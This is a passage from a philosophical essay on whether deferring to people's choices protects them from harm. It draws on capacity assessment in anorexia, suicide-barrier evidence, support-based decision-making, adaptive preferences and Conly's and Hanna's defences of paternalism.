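This conflict matters for deference because if Beth wants to eat and finds that she can't, a helper who gets her to eat is siding with one of her own wishes, much as Ruth's carer does by putting out the exercise mat. *Problems of Control*, which compares anorexia with alcohol dependence, reports that participants in research by Tan's group had great difficulty eating and accepting treatment even when they wanted to. English judges have relied on impaired control of this kind. In one case the judge found that a woman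 known as E lacked capacity because, although she understood the facts, an "obsessive fear of weight gain" overpowered all her other thoughts and left her unable to weigh them. A judge can reason this way without condemning anyone's values, but the reasoning doesn't apply to a patient who has no wish to eat and feels no struggle, so the question about altered values remains for her.

People can also easily apply such reasoning to everyone with the diagnosis. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes a member of the public who watched a hearing about a patient called Pam. Pam had argued her case eloquently, and the observer wondered whether any patient with anorexia could count as capable. The article stresses that the illness can deeply affect a person's thinking about food and weight while leaving their judgement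 about money or other matters fairly intact.

But many patients with anorexia do pass. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues of 70 women with the illness, in which clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Doctors also disagree about individual patients. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, researchers described one patient to 223 doctors. Among those in Japan, 23% thought she lacked capacity, compared with 32% in Britain and 35% in the United States. Of the 69 who gave reasons for finding that she lacked capacity, 48 cited the psychopathology of anorexia. This may be fair if they meant that the illness had visibly distorted her reasoning. But if they meant only that she had anorexia, they were assuming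 what they were supposed to test. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports that critics find this circular logic in such assessments.

In the interviews for *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026), patients mostly described inpatient treatment negatively, whether or not they had agreed to it. But many came to think it had been necessary, especially for restoring their nutrition.

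### Calling a choice non-autonomous because it is harmful

The same circularity can affect patients with no diagnosis. *How Autonomy Can Legitimate Beneficial Coercion* (White, 2017) describes a marathon runner whose damaged leg has ended his career. He wants experimental surgery with a 10% chance of restoring his ability to run and a 50% chance of putting him in a wheelchair. If running is at the centre of his life, he may think the gamble is worth taking. But an assessor who can't imagine choosing those odds may conclude that the runner hasn't understood them.

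White traces such mistakes to an expectation that people who decide for themselves will pursue their own good. Since they usually do, a choice that looks bad for someone suggests that something has gone wrong in how he decided. This inference is sometimes reasonable, because a strange choice can be the first sign of a delusion. But it can also be wrong, because the runner may have a different view of his own good from the assessor's, or may knowingly sacrifice his good for something else, as people do for their children or their principles. White adds that once an assessor has classed a choice as non-autonomous, he can override it without feeling that he has disrespected anyone, so he never has to defend the override as paternalism. She would rather he admitted to worrying about the patient's welfare and argued for interfering on that basis.

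If the sufficiency claim covers only autonomous choices, and every seriously harmful choice counts as non-autonomous, then deference can never do serious harm. That makes the claim true by definition, as a simple desire theory does. To avoid this, helpers have to apply the conditions for autonomy without considering the result. One check is to ask whether anyone would have called for an assessment if Ruth had agreed to the care home for reasons as muddled as her reasons for going home. If not, the doctor is probably reacting to her answer rather than her reasoning.

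The opposite danger is that conditions loose enough for the runner to meet are also met by people whose choices have little to do with self-government. Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, imagines Tim, who is 30 and has colon cancer. Prompt surgery would very probably cure him, but he declines it because he has temporarily lost his taste for living, perhaps after reading too much existential philosophy. A psychiatrist finds no depression or other disorder and expects him to love life again within a year or so. Tim agrees that he would choose differently next year, but he doesn't see why that should matter now.

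Walker thinks Tim's choice doesn't count as self-rule, because Tim lets a passing wish destroy all his future interests. Yet Tim is informed, nobody is pressing him, and under the Mental Capacity Act a person can lack capacity only if they have an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. A doctor who follows the law will let him die of a curable cancer. If Tim would have been glad to be alive, that is a grave harm. In that case, deferring only to informed, voluntary and capable choices isn't enough to avoid gravely harming the people one helps.

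A defender could add a condition that Tim fails, such as giving proper weight to the future, but many smokers would fail it too. Walker also describes William, who never gets round to the exercises that would save his knee, although he fully believes he should do them. If William's choices don't count as autonomous, many of everyone else's don't either. Walker concludes that no adequate account of autonomy will let doctors determine which particular choices to abide by, and that medicine should concentrate on respecting autonomous people instead.

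### Whether waiting helps

A helper who doubts someone's choice can sometimes delay it. Delay interferes with the person much less than overriding them, and the helper doesn't have to judge their values. If an infection makes Ruth delirious on Monday, her doctor can treat it and ask her again on Friday. Marcó-García and colleagues describe a study of 160 psychiatric inpatients in which the proportion who lacked capacity fell from 24.3% at admission to 5.4% at follow-up. Waiting helped less at the Maudsley, where about six in ten of the patients whom researchers saw again still lacked capacity after a month.

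The most important evidence about delay concerns suicide. In 1978 the American psychologist Richard Seiden published a follow-up of 515 people who had been stopped from killing themselves at a bridge in California between 1937 and 1971. After an average of more than 26 years, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. If people who try to kill themselves were acting on a settled decision, stopping them would usually only postpone their suicides.

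This is strong evidence against the idea that people in such a crisis will inevitably find another way to kill themselves. It doesn't show that all of them were glad to be stopped, or that none of them had capacity. The people whom police or passers-by manage to stop may be more hesitant than those they don't, and someone who moved away and died elsewhere could be missing from the records. A few per cent later died by suicide, a far higher rate than in the general population, so a person who has been stopped still needs help.

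Barriers impose a delay without anyone having to assess the person. In a 2020 Cochrane review of 14 studies, Chukwudi Okolie and colleagues found that barriers and similar measures reduced deaths by suicide at the protected sites by roughly nine-tenths. Most of the studies only compared the years before and after, so other changes may explain some of the fall. People might also have gone elsewhere. Jane Pirkis and colleagues (2013) found that deaths rose at nearby sites, but by much less than they fell at the protected ones, so total such deaths in the cities concerned fell by 28%.

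A barrier on a bridge restricts everyone slightly, but most people who cross lose only a little of the view. Even someone who greatly values autonomy can support barriers, because they give a temporary wish to die time to pass and leave people free to go on with their lives. Delay suits the healthy man of 20 who asks for a lethal drug the week after his girlfriend leaves him. It helps Beth less, because her wish not to eat may last for years while her body weakens. For Tim, a delay long enough to recover his love of life would let the cancer spread, so waiting would have much the same result as deferring to him.

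### Support instead of substitution

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities of 2006 challenges soft paternalists' assumption that when someone can't decide, somebody else must decide for her. Under Article 12, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity here means the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law recognises, which is different from the mental ability to make decisions well.

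In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention held that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity, and that states should replace all systems of substitute decision-making with support. It objected that officials apply tests like the one in the Mental Capacity Act to disabled people in a discriminatory way, and that using them presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind. If nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, the committee said, those who act for her should follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than their view of her best interests.

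The evidence on assessment partly supports both objections. The same sample of patients produced estimates of 1.86% and 34.9%, and doctors reading about the same woman with anorexia divided roughly two to one. Marcó-García and colleagues report two studies in which Black patients were less likely than White patients to be assessed as having capacity. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, self-harm and substance misuse together. That may mean the assessments were fair, but if the diagnoses were themselves biased, adjusting for them would also hide bias in the assessments.

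Supporting Ruth might mean talking to her in the mornings, when she is most alert, and asking an old friend to go through the options with her. She could also spend a week in the care home before she decides. English law already requires practicable steps of this kind. If Ruth still can't weigh the options after this help, under the Act someone else decides in her best interests, while the committee would have her supporters go on looking for what she wants.

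Governments have responded to the convention in different ways. When they ratified it, Canada and Australia declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. England has kept its functional test. Spain, as Marcó-García and colleagues describe, has replaced verdicts of incapacity with verdicts that provide support, under which people close to a patient help her make decisions without replacing her will.

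The best evidence on whether support works comes from trials of crisis planning in psychiatry. Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 394 people in France who had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a related illness and had recently been hospitalised against their will. Half could prepare a statement of what they wanted in a future crisis, with help from a peer worker who had also lived through mental illness. Over the next year, doctors admitted 27% of this group compulsorily, compared with 40% of the others. An English trial of 569 patients by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) found that plans made jointly by patients and their clinical teams had no significant effect on compulsory admissions (18% with plans, 20% without). The researchers reported that many teams took little real part in the planning, so the quality of the support may explain the difference between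 the trials. The trials show that good support can reduce the need to override people, but they measured compulsion, so they don't show that following people's wishes in a crisis does them no harm.

Since 2017, doctors in Norway have generally had to lift a compulsory treatment order if the patient has capacity to consent. *Increased autonomy with capacity-based mental health legislation in Norway* reports interviews with twelve people whose orders ended because of this law. More than two years later, almost all were receiving the same care as before. They felt that staff respected them more and that they had more say in their treatment, though some were still passive after years of coercion. Compulsion may have added little to these patients' care. But doctors had judged all twelve to be capable, so the interviews don't show what would happen if orders were lifted for people who lack capacity.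 People who had relapsed badly may also have been less likely to give an interview.

Critics of the General Comment, including the psychologist Melvyn Freeman and colleagues in 2015, argued that abolishing substitute decisions would leave some very ill people without treatment that would restore their ability to choose. George Szmukler, one of the researchers on the Maudsley study, has proposed a compromise based on two of the convention's terms. He takes a person's "will" to be her deeper and more lasting commitments and her "preferences" to be what she currently wants, and he argues that helpers should give priority to her will when the two conflict. This would justify stopping a woman with bipolar disorder from giving away her savings during a manic episode if she has always wanted to keep them.

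This proposal comes very close to soft paternalism, because someone else has to judge which of the woman's wishes express her will. But that is a better question than what would be best for her, since the answer has to come from her own life. However, Beth may have no settled commitments from before her illness, and an unconscious stranger may arrive at the hospital without anyone who knows him. In such cases, doctors have nothing from which to interpret the patient's will, and until they learn more they can only do what they think is best for the patient.

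## What if people want too little because of how they have lived?

Helpers who interpret a person's will from how she has lived assume that her life has left her able to want what is good for her. Suppose Doris, who is 78, has the bed next to Ruth's. Doris's hip is worn out and hurts at every step. A surgeon offers to replace it, which would very probably let her walk to the shops again without pain. Doris understands this but says no, explaining that she manages and doesn't want a fuss. She left school at 14 to keep house for her father and then married Frank, and both men called her selfish whenever she wanted something for herself.

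Doris is informed, nobody is pressing her, and she would pass any test of capacity. She also gives the same answer however the surgeon phrases the question, so he has no conflicting wish of hers to follow instead. Yet if he defers to her, she may spend ten years in pain that an operation would have ended. Philosophers call a wish like hers an adaptive preference if it comes from adjusting to poor or unjust conditions. Such wishes are a harder problem for the sufficiency claim than ignorance, pressure or confusion, because a helper can follow every rule about valid choices and still leave someone badly off.

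### Sour grapes and low expectations

The social theorist Jon Elster took his standard example from a fable in which a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them, because they are sour. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Elster thought this happens unconsciously. Wanting what we can't have is unpleasant, and the fox escapes the discomfort by no longer wanting the grapes. Elster used the fable against utilitarians who count only people's preferences. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing if someone fences off the grapes, although he dislikes them only because he can't get them.

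The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with lifelong deprivation. People who have never had much may learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what they have some chance of getting. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes their subjective well-being as higher than their circumstances warrant. Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, but only about one in forty described herself as ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. This is evidence of how the widows saw their health rather than what they wanted, though a woman who thinks she is well is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

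The philosopher Martha Nussbaum interviewed poor women in India. One of them, Vasanti, had stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot in life, and she had not thought that she had a right to anything better. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in a desert village without reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to discuss them. Afterwards they began demanding water and electricity.

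These cases are a problem for both hedonists and desire theorists. If welfare is contentment, or getting what one wants, a cheerful widow who wants very little is doing well, and a helper who gives her very little does not harm her. Anyone who thinks she is badly off must either accept an objective-list theory or hold that only some of her desires count.

### What is she choosing between?

Before the surgeon decides Doris wants too little, he should find out what she thinks the alternatives are. Perhaps Frank can't cook or get to the toilet alone, and she believes nobody would look after him while she recovered. In that case she may want a new hip very much, but want Frank to be safe even more.

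In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) makes this point with a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. When she learns that she lacks the talent to compose, she takes up philosophy. If she still ranks the three careers as before, she hasn't adapted her preferences. They are adaptive in an interesting sense only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to being a great composer. So the surgeon might ask Doris whether she would have the operation if someone stayed with Frank for six weeks. If she says yes, she needs a carer for Frank, and her upbringing may have little to do with her refusal.

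Outsiders can easily miss this difference. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion and wear veils in public. They know that seclusion limits their education and makes them depend on men. They also say that it gives them a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan warns against treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". The economist Bina Agarwal argued in 1997 that women may go along with an unequal household only because they lack options. She added that some who comply outwardly resist in secret, for instance by hiding savings from their husbands.

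Accepting a bad bargain can therefore be reasonable, and a helper who blocks it may leave the woman with something worse. As Enoch puts it, taking away her best option without changing the conditions that made it her best adds insult to injury. But he also points out that choosing one option over another doesn't mean consenting to have only those two. Mill defended the legality of polygamous marriage among the Mormons because the women entered it voluntarily, and he observed that many women might prefer being one of several wives to not being a wife at all. A woman who chooses such a marriage over staying single hasn't thereby agreed to live where those are the only choices. A helper can respect her decision and still try to get her better options, though doing so has its own difficulties.

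Philosophers disagree about how many apparently adaptive preferences are really bargains. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* contrasts Nussbaum's theory of adaptive preference with Harriet Baber's view that poor women are choosing rationally within tight constraints. According to the essay, neither satisfactorily explains why some women who gain access to small loans still prefer a subordinate position at home. If they had submitted only because they had no money, we might expect a loan to change their minds. A defender of Baber could reply that even with a loan, a woman who defies her husband may lose her neighbours' respect.

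### Women leaders and girls' ambitions

A natural experiment in India provides better evidence that people's wishes change with their conditions. A 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compares villages where the post had been reserved with villages where it never had been, using 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages.

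In the villages without reserved posts, ambitions for girls were lower than for boys. Beaman and colleagues found that this gap was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents where the law had required a woman leader for two election cycles. According to J-PAL, a research network that summarises such experiments, boys in the villages without reserved posts were 6% more likely than girls to attend school, and girls did 79 minutes more housework a day. In villages that had had a woman leader for two cycles, the schooling gap had disappeared and the housework gap was 18 minutes smaller. The researchers found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they concluded that the leaders had acted mainly as role models.

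A lottery decided which villages had to have women leaders, so the results are strong evidence that the leaders caused the change. A girl who told the researchers she wanted little schooling might have wanted more if the lottery had picked her village, so a helper who deferred to her wish would partly be deferring to the result of the lottery.

The experiment can't show which wishes were authentic, though. The lottery influenced the girls with women leaders just as much as the others. If we feel that the more ambitious girls were expressing what they really wanted, that may be only because we think education is good for girls. The experiment also doesn't show whether the girls' preferences changed in Enoch's sense. Some may always have wanted to stay at school, and only now thought it possible or found that their parents would allow it. And since the figures are averages, a teacher in a village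 without a woman leader couldn't use them to tell which of her pupils would have wanted more.

### Is the wish her own?

A defender of the sufficiency claim could again reply that the choice isn't autonomous. Whether this reply works in Doris's case depends on what autonomy is.

Procedural theories don't restrict what an autonomous person may desire. One such theory holds that a desire is someone's own if she endorses it on reflection. Marilyn Friedman considers a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. If those beliefs are what she really cares about, Friedman thinks her choice to stay can be autonomous, though less so than if she rejected norms that devalue her autonomy. John Christman asks instead whether a person would have resisted a desire if she had paid attention to how it was forming. Doris passes that test because she thinks her father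 brought her up well.

A thorough upbringing can produce both a desire and the person's approval of it. Paul Benson describes an 18-year-old student who does well at everything but feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects to Christman that norms about appearance are so deeply ingrained that she might not have resisted them even if she had watched them take hold.

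Substantive theories avoid this result by making values or social conditions part of what autonomy is. Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife who wears what her husband likes, moves house for his career and counts her own interests as less important than his. He thinks she lacks autonomy because she fails to treat herself as his moral equal. Marina Oshana thinks autonomy requires real power over the main affairs of one's life, so a medieval serf lacks it even if he endorses his position. Her theory is one of several relational theories, which hold that a person's autonomy depends on her relationships and social conditions. Other relational theories are procedural and treat these only as causes that help or hinder reflection.

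In *Autonomy*, Stoljar uses a relational theory to argue that informed consent isn't enough for autonomy. From 1932 to 1972, American researchers studied 600 poor Black men in the Tuskegee syphilis study. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin from the 399 who had syphilis after it became available in 1947. This deception alone made the men's consent worthless. But Stoljar argues that even an informed decision to take part would probably not have been autonomous, because the men had few real options, others did not recognise them as equals, and they probably didn't see themselves as the researchers' equals either.

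She also discusses Catriona Mackenzie's contrast between two women in cases about ending life-preserving treatment. Ms B, a 43-year-old former social worker, was paralysed from the neck down and asked her doctors to switch off her ventilator. Mackenzie thinks Ms B acted from a sense of her own worth. Mrs H lost a leg to bone cancer, and her husband left her because of her disability. On Mackenzie's account, Mrs H couldn't see her life as worth living without him, and this impaired her autonomy.

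Most people would agree with Mackenzie that a woman's life can be worth living without her husband. But a doctor who questions Mrs H's decision for this reason relies on a view about what makes a life good. Someone else might say that Ms B had absorbed a common prejudice about disabled lives, as had the consultants who misjudged Jane Campbell. To decide which woman's low estimate of her future is a symptom of social conditions, the doctor needs some idea of how good each future would be.

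The sufficiency claim therefore has a problem on either view of autonomy. If autonomy is procedural, Doris is autonomous, and deferring to her may leave her in pain for years. If autonomy requires good values or fair conditions, the claim is more likely to be true, but the surgeon can't tell whose wishes to follow without knowing a good deal about how people should live, and deference was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

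Theories that make autonomy depend on good social conditions may also leave oppressed people less protected from paternalism. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that this is a perverse implication of using such theories to limit paternalism. If oppression by itself makes people less autonomous, a rule against overriding autonomous choices gives oppressed people less protection than it gives their oppressors.

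Andrea Westlund looks for a middle way. She compares two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate role. Only one is ready to answer other people's criticisms of it, and Westlund counts her as autonomous even if the critics never persuade her. A helper can apply this test simply by talking to someone. But a person who has completely absorbed an oppressive norm may defend it confidently, as Doris might if the surgeon asked her what was wrong with putting oneself first.

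### Preferences that come from injustice

Enoch proposes looking at what caused a preference. He separates two values that people call autonomy. Sovereignty means having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation means living by one's own deep commitments. His main example is a woman in a patriarchal community who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. He argues that when she does this because an unjust social order has shaped her preferences, her commitments aren't really her own, even if she endorses them. If she did it purely out of love, in a society that expected no such thing, he would see no failure of autonomy.

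A preference connected with injustice can still be a person's own. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man in a room with a piano for years, and the man comes to love playing it. Enoch thinks this love is the man's own, because the injustice of his captivity played no part in producing it. He also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and that someone can make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and still endorsing it.

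He draws what he calls a "dangerous conclusion": the more injustice has shaped a choice, the weaker the usual autonomy-based reason for leaving it alone, and that reason may vanish. He stresses that this isn't a reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, and outsiders find it very hard to tell a preference shaped by injustice from a sensible choice among bad options. Overriding the woman may also still violate her sovereignty.

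If Doris's father and husband treated her unjustly, then on Enoch's view her refusal deserves less deference than it seems to. But suppose nobody wronged her, and she learned to do without on a remote farm where the harvests failed. Enoch accepts that such preferences may have no autonomy deficit, provided the person has no deeper wish to be rid of them. Her hip would hurt just as much, so even if helpers could trace every preference to its cause and ignore those that came from injustice, they could still do harm by deferring to the rest.

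Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, argues that Enoch's criterion also discounts too many preferences. In one example, a gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. Since he can't defeat the oppression by himself, he grudgingly joins a group of activists, and over the years he comes to value working with them more than he would value succeeding alone. He has this new preference because of oppression, but it seems strange to say that the preference isn't his. Pettigrew also suspects that the criterion is circular. A society might train women to care for others and men to pursue their own interests, neither to an extreme, and then give everyone a role that suits them. Whether this is unjust seems to depend partly on whether the women's preferences are really theirs, but on Enoch's account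 that depends on whether the society is unjust.

Pettigrew has since suggested, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), that what matters is how unjust pressure creates a preference. In one example, Holt never wanted children but has one because a partner and a punitive society insist. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees it, and games that once seemed dull become a way of growing close. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt then agrees to a second child, this consent is fully effective, because paying close attention to the first left Holt free to make up their own mind. Someone who became self-denying to avoid punishment had much less of that freedom. Doris sounds more like the self-denying person, but to be sure, the surgeon would have to find out what happened in her father's kitchen more than sixty years ago.

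### Asking again

Serene Khader thinks helpers don't need to settle whether such preferences are autonomous. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably give it up after examining it and living in better conditions. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants public institutions to respond with a "deliberative perfectionist" approach. It is perfectionist because it assumes some things are good for people whether or not they want them, and deliberative because helpers have to work out with the people concerned what those things are and whether a particular preference conflicts with them.

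On this approach, the surgeon may suspect that Doris wants too little, since being able to walk without pain is uncontroversially part of flourishing. His suspicion gives him a reason to talk to her. He might learn about Frank and find someone to stay with him, or introduce her to a woman her age who has had the operation. In other cases, the helper might learn that she was wrong. If the Pirzadi women explained how much their standing matters to them, a helper who had thought only about schooling might change her mind.

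Doris would still make the final decision, so this is close to deference, but the surgeon goes back to her because he thinks the pain is bad for her. A helper with no view of her welfare would have accepted her first answer. Khader's helpers therefore need at least a rough idea of a decent life. A short list of its elements that most cultures share will cause fewer mistakes than a detailed one, although it will miss some losses.

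Talking to Doris carries another risk, because a woman who has spent her life giving way to men may give way to the surgeon too. If she signs the consent form because he seems to want the operation so much, she will be denying herself again, and she will face major surgery she doesn't want. He can reduce this risk by asking a nurse to talk to her alone and by making it easy for her to say no. If she says no, he can't operate, and she may limp for the rest of her life because she learned as a girl not to ask for things.

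## Do people come to less harm when helpers override their wishes?

Replacing Doris's hip without her agreement would be a serious assault, and no decent surgeon would do it, but she would probably be walking to the shops again within a few months. Whether she would be better off matters because the comparative version of the sufficiency claim is that deference does less harm than other ways of helping. Ignorance, shifting wishes and low expectations are reasons to doubt Doris's judgement, but they don't yet give us reason to trust anyone else's.

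### Conly's case for coercion

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, imagines sitting next to a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If she told him what it was and he didn't believe her, she would grab his arm. She thinks it would be gratuitously cruel to respect his decision and let him drink it. She argues that many everyday choices are like his.

Conly starts from evidence that people reason badly in predictable ways. For example, we tend to stick with whatever option we already have, and we let irrelevant numbers influence our estimates. Intelligence and education don't protect us much. These mistakes defeat our own goals, since someone who takes up smoking doesn't want cancer and will probably regret starting. Telling people the facts often isn't enough, as people still take up smoking. Taxes and nudges help, but they leave the bad option available,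 and about a fifth of American adults were still smoking when Conly wrote. She concludes that governments should sometimes remove the option. She would ban cigarettes, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow.

Conly doesn't think soft paternalism solves this problem, because she doubts that we can separate it from hard paternalism. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet "sort of know" the risk, as she puts it, because they know that it is dangerous but haven't vividly imagined life with a head injury. If that counts as being informed, a soft paternalist must let them ride without a helmet, but if it doesn't, hardly anyone is informed about anything. She would therefore ask whether a particular interference does more good than harm, instead of looking for a dividing line.

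She sets four tests. A measure must advance people's own long-term goals, work, bring benefits that exceed its costs (including how people feel about it), and be the most efficient way to get the result. New York City's 2008 ban on adding trans-fats to restaurant food passes all four. Getting 2% more of one's calories from these fats raises the incidence of heart disease in women by 23%, according to a study she cites. A year-long campaign for voluntary change had failed, but after the ban the share of restaurants using the fats fell from 50% to less than 2%. Diners lost nothing they valued, because other fats taste as good. Eric Brandt and colleagues (2017) later compared counties in New York State with and without such bans. Three or more years after the bans began, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by about 6% more in the counties with bans.

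Another New York proposal does badly on the same tests. In 2010 the city asked to stop people from buying sugary drinks with food stamps. Conly doubts that this would work, since soda is cheap and people could buy it with other money. People also plainly enjoy soda, and the rule might imply that poor people don't deserve small luxuries.

The trans-fats ban is good evidence that interference can prevent harm but weak evidence for overriding people's wishes, because hardly anyone wished to eat trans-fats. Denbow (2014), in a review also titled *Against autonomy*, makes the related point that a limit on restaurant portions mostly restricts restaurants, and a customer who wants more fries can order twice. Cigarettes are a harder test, because smokers do want them when they light up. The fall in smoking has weakened Conly's argument that gentler methods aren't enough. By 2022 the proportion of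 American adults who smoked had fallen to 11.6%, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, without any ban on cigarettes (though some smokers had switched to vaping). Bhutan banned tobacco sales in 2004, struggled with smuggling, and lifted the ban in 2021.

### Hanna on acting in people's best interest

Conly wants governments, not neighbours or relatives, to act on her argument. Private people decide without experts or the public checking them, and they would drive one another mad by interfering. She has since said she is inclined to accept more paternalism in some parts of medicine, provided it comes from openly stated rules and serves the patient's own goals. Ruth's doctor therefore can't cite her to justify doing as he thinks best.

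According to Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest*, by the philosopher Jason Hanna (not the Hanna whose definition of harm we began with), Hanna holds that advancing a person's interests always counts in favour of an intervention. He also thinks intervening is permissible whenever it is in the person's best interest overall and wrongs nobody else. Unlike Conly, he doesn't limit this to cases where people are mistaken about how to achieve their own goals.

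Hanna thinks many complaints about paternalism are really complaints about doing it badly. If the police enforce drug laws mostly against black people, that is a reason to object to discriminatory drug laws, but not necessarily to a fair law that protects people from themselves. He also criticizes Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Feinberg would not force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would let the state make them take a safety course first, so that their choice is properly voluntary. Hanna argues that if a rider's own good justifies forcing her to take the course, Feinberg has accepted the paternalist's reason. If her own good can't justify it, requiring the course is as objectionable as requiring a helmet.

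A defender of Feinberg could reply that the course takes only an afternoon and leaves the final decision to the rider. The course does burden the rider less than the other measure, but Hanna can accept this and still say that the rider's good justifies both.

Hanna's principle applies only when an intervention really is in the person's best interest and so can't leave her worse off overall. We therefore can't use it to work out how often overriding people would be right. To apply it to Ruth or Doris, a helper must first know what is best for them, and a helper who is mistaken about that will feel just as justified as one who isn't.

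### Means, ends and the weight of each

Conly tries to reduce what helpers need to know by having them adopt people's own ends. Her opponents reply that psychology casts doubt on people's ends as well as their choice of means. If Sugden is right that someone's preference between cake and fruit can depend on which is at the front of the display, perhaps there is no true preference for a paternalist to serve. Conly answers that this instability mostly affects our choice of means. She says we may be confused about which mortgage to take, but we never come to think that homelessness is satisfactory. She accepts that paternalism is impractical where people have no definite desires.

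But people can have stable ends without a stable ranking of them. Ruth has long wanted both to be safe and to live in her own house. When these conflict, she has to decide how much risk to accept to stay in her house, rather than correct a mistake about means. Her doctor can't infer her answer from the fact that she values both. In his review of *Against Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin lists people who put something else above their health, including cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and pregnant women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby. He doesn't think such people are typical, but a helper who assumed that health came first would misjudge all of them.

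Critics therefore worry that a paternalist who claims not to want to change people's values will still change how much weight each value gets. Someone who loves fried food and also wants a long life may think the food is worth losing three years. If the state makes her eat as though those years mattered more, it has replaced her judgement of what they are worth. Scoccia similarly argues that Thaler and Sunstein don't take the true preferences of the people they nudge seriously enough to claim that they only correct mistakes about means.

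Conly can answer that her third test counts the pleasure people would lose. That is partly why she rejects the food-stamp rule and thinks banning every dangerous activity, including skiing, would be counterproductive. She treats cigarettes differently because most smokers say they want to stop, while soda drinkers aren't just quieting a craving. She has said she would withdraw her opposition if smokers turned out to prefer smoking to being healthy. This is a fair answer where there is good evidence of regret, but it doesn't help with Doris, who has never said she regrets anything.

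Overriding people's wishes can leave most of them better off and still harm the rest. Suppose a ban makes eighty people better off by one unit each, and makes another twenty worse off by three units each because they had weighed the risks correctly for themselves. The ban passes the cost-benefit test by 80 to 60, but it has harmed twenty people who would have been fine if the state had left them alone, much as deferring to everyone harms the few whose choices go badly wrong. The calculation gets harder as a paternalist tries to include more of people's goals. Conly's *Moral Paternalism* (2018) extends her view of welfare to people's interest in living by their moral values, which vary more than their wish to avoid heart disease.

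### Is it disrespectful?

Many people's first objection to paternalism is that it treats adults like children. Conly replies that it needn't rank some people above others, since everyone makes these mistakes. A legislator who restricts the sale of cakes can be no wiser than the customers, as long as he makes the decision when he isn't standing hungry in front of the counter. She also denies that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities can be an insult, since nobody is offended when we assume that a stranger can't do quantum mechanics. In her view, it is more demeaning to claim a power of reasoning that we don't have.

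Conly borrows another argument from the philosopher Judith Thomson. Most people think that if you are lying unconscious under a fallen tree, a surgeon may cut off your leg to save your life, but not to save a stranger's. Imposing a burden on someone is easier to justify when she is the one who benefits. Yet we often force people to bear burdens for others, as when we tax them, and don't usually call it disrespectful. Conly asks why it should be worse to make them bear one for their own benefit. She concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the patient under the tree is unconscious and would presumably agree. Thomson would respect a refusal from someone who was awake.

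*Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, objects that Conly confuses respect with concern for welfare. A friend who throws your cigarettes in the bin while you protest may be very concerned about you, but she isn't respecting you. This seems right, and it shows that respect requires more than an accurate view of someone's weaknesses. In *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, Barilan (2011) argues that forcibly stopping a competent person from doing something irrational and self-destructive offends her dignity but doesn't disrespect her autonomy, because her act isn't really autonomous.

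If either of them is right, overriding someone wrongs her, though it could still leave her better off. The objection bears on harm only if people lose something they care about when others take decisions away from them. Cohen, who finds Hanna's arguments "immensely compelling", argues that they can. He describes a smoker who doesn't want cancer but would rather be free to ruin her health than have others protect her from herself. She sees that freedom as part of a good life. On a desire theory, a smoking ban could make her worse off even if it added ten years to her life.

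Conly can count this loss as a disadvantage of overriding people's wishes. Gerald Dworkin thinks she would still misunderstand the value of liberty by treating it as one good among others, to be traded away whenever doing so produces more good overall. But even he doesn't conclude that people should always be free to make bad decisions for themselves.

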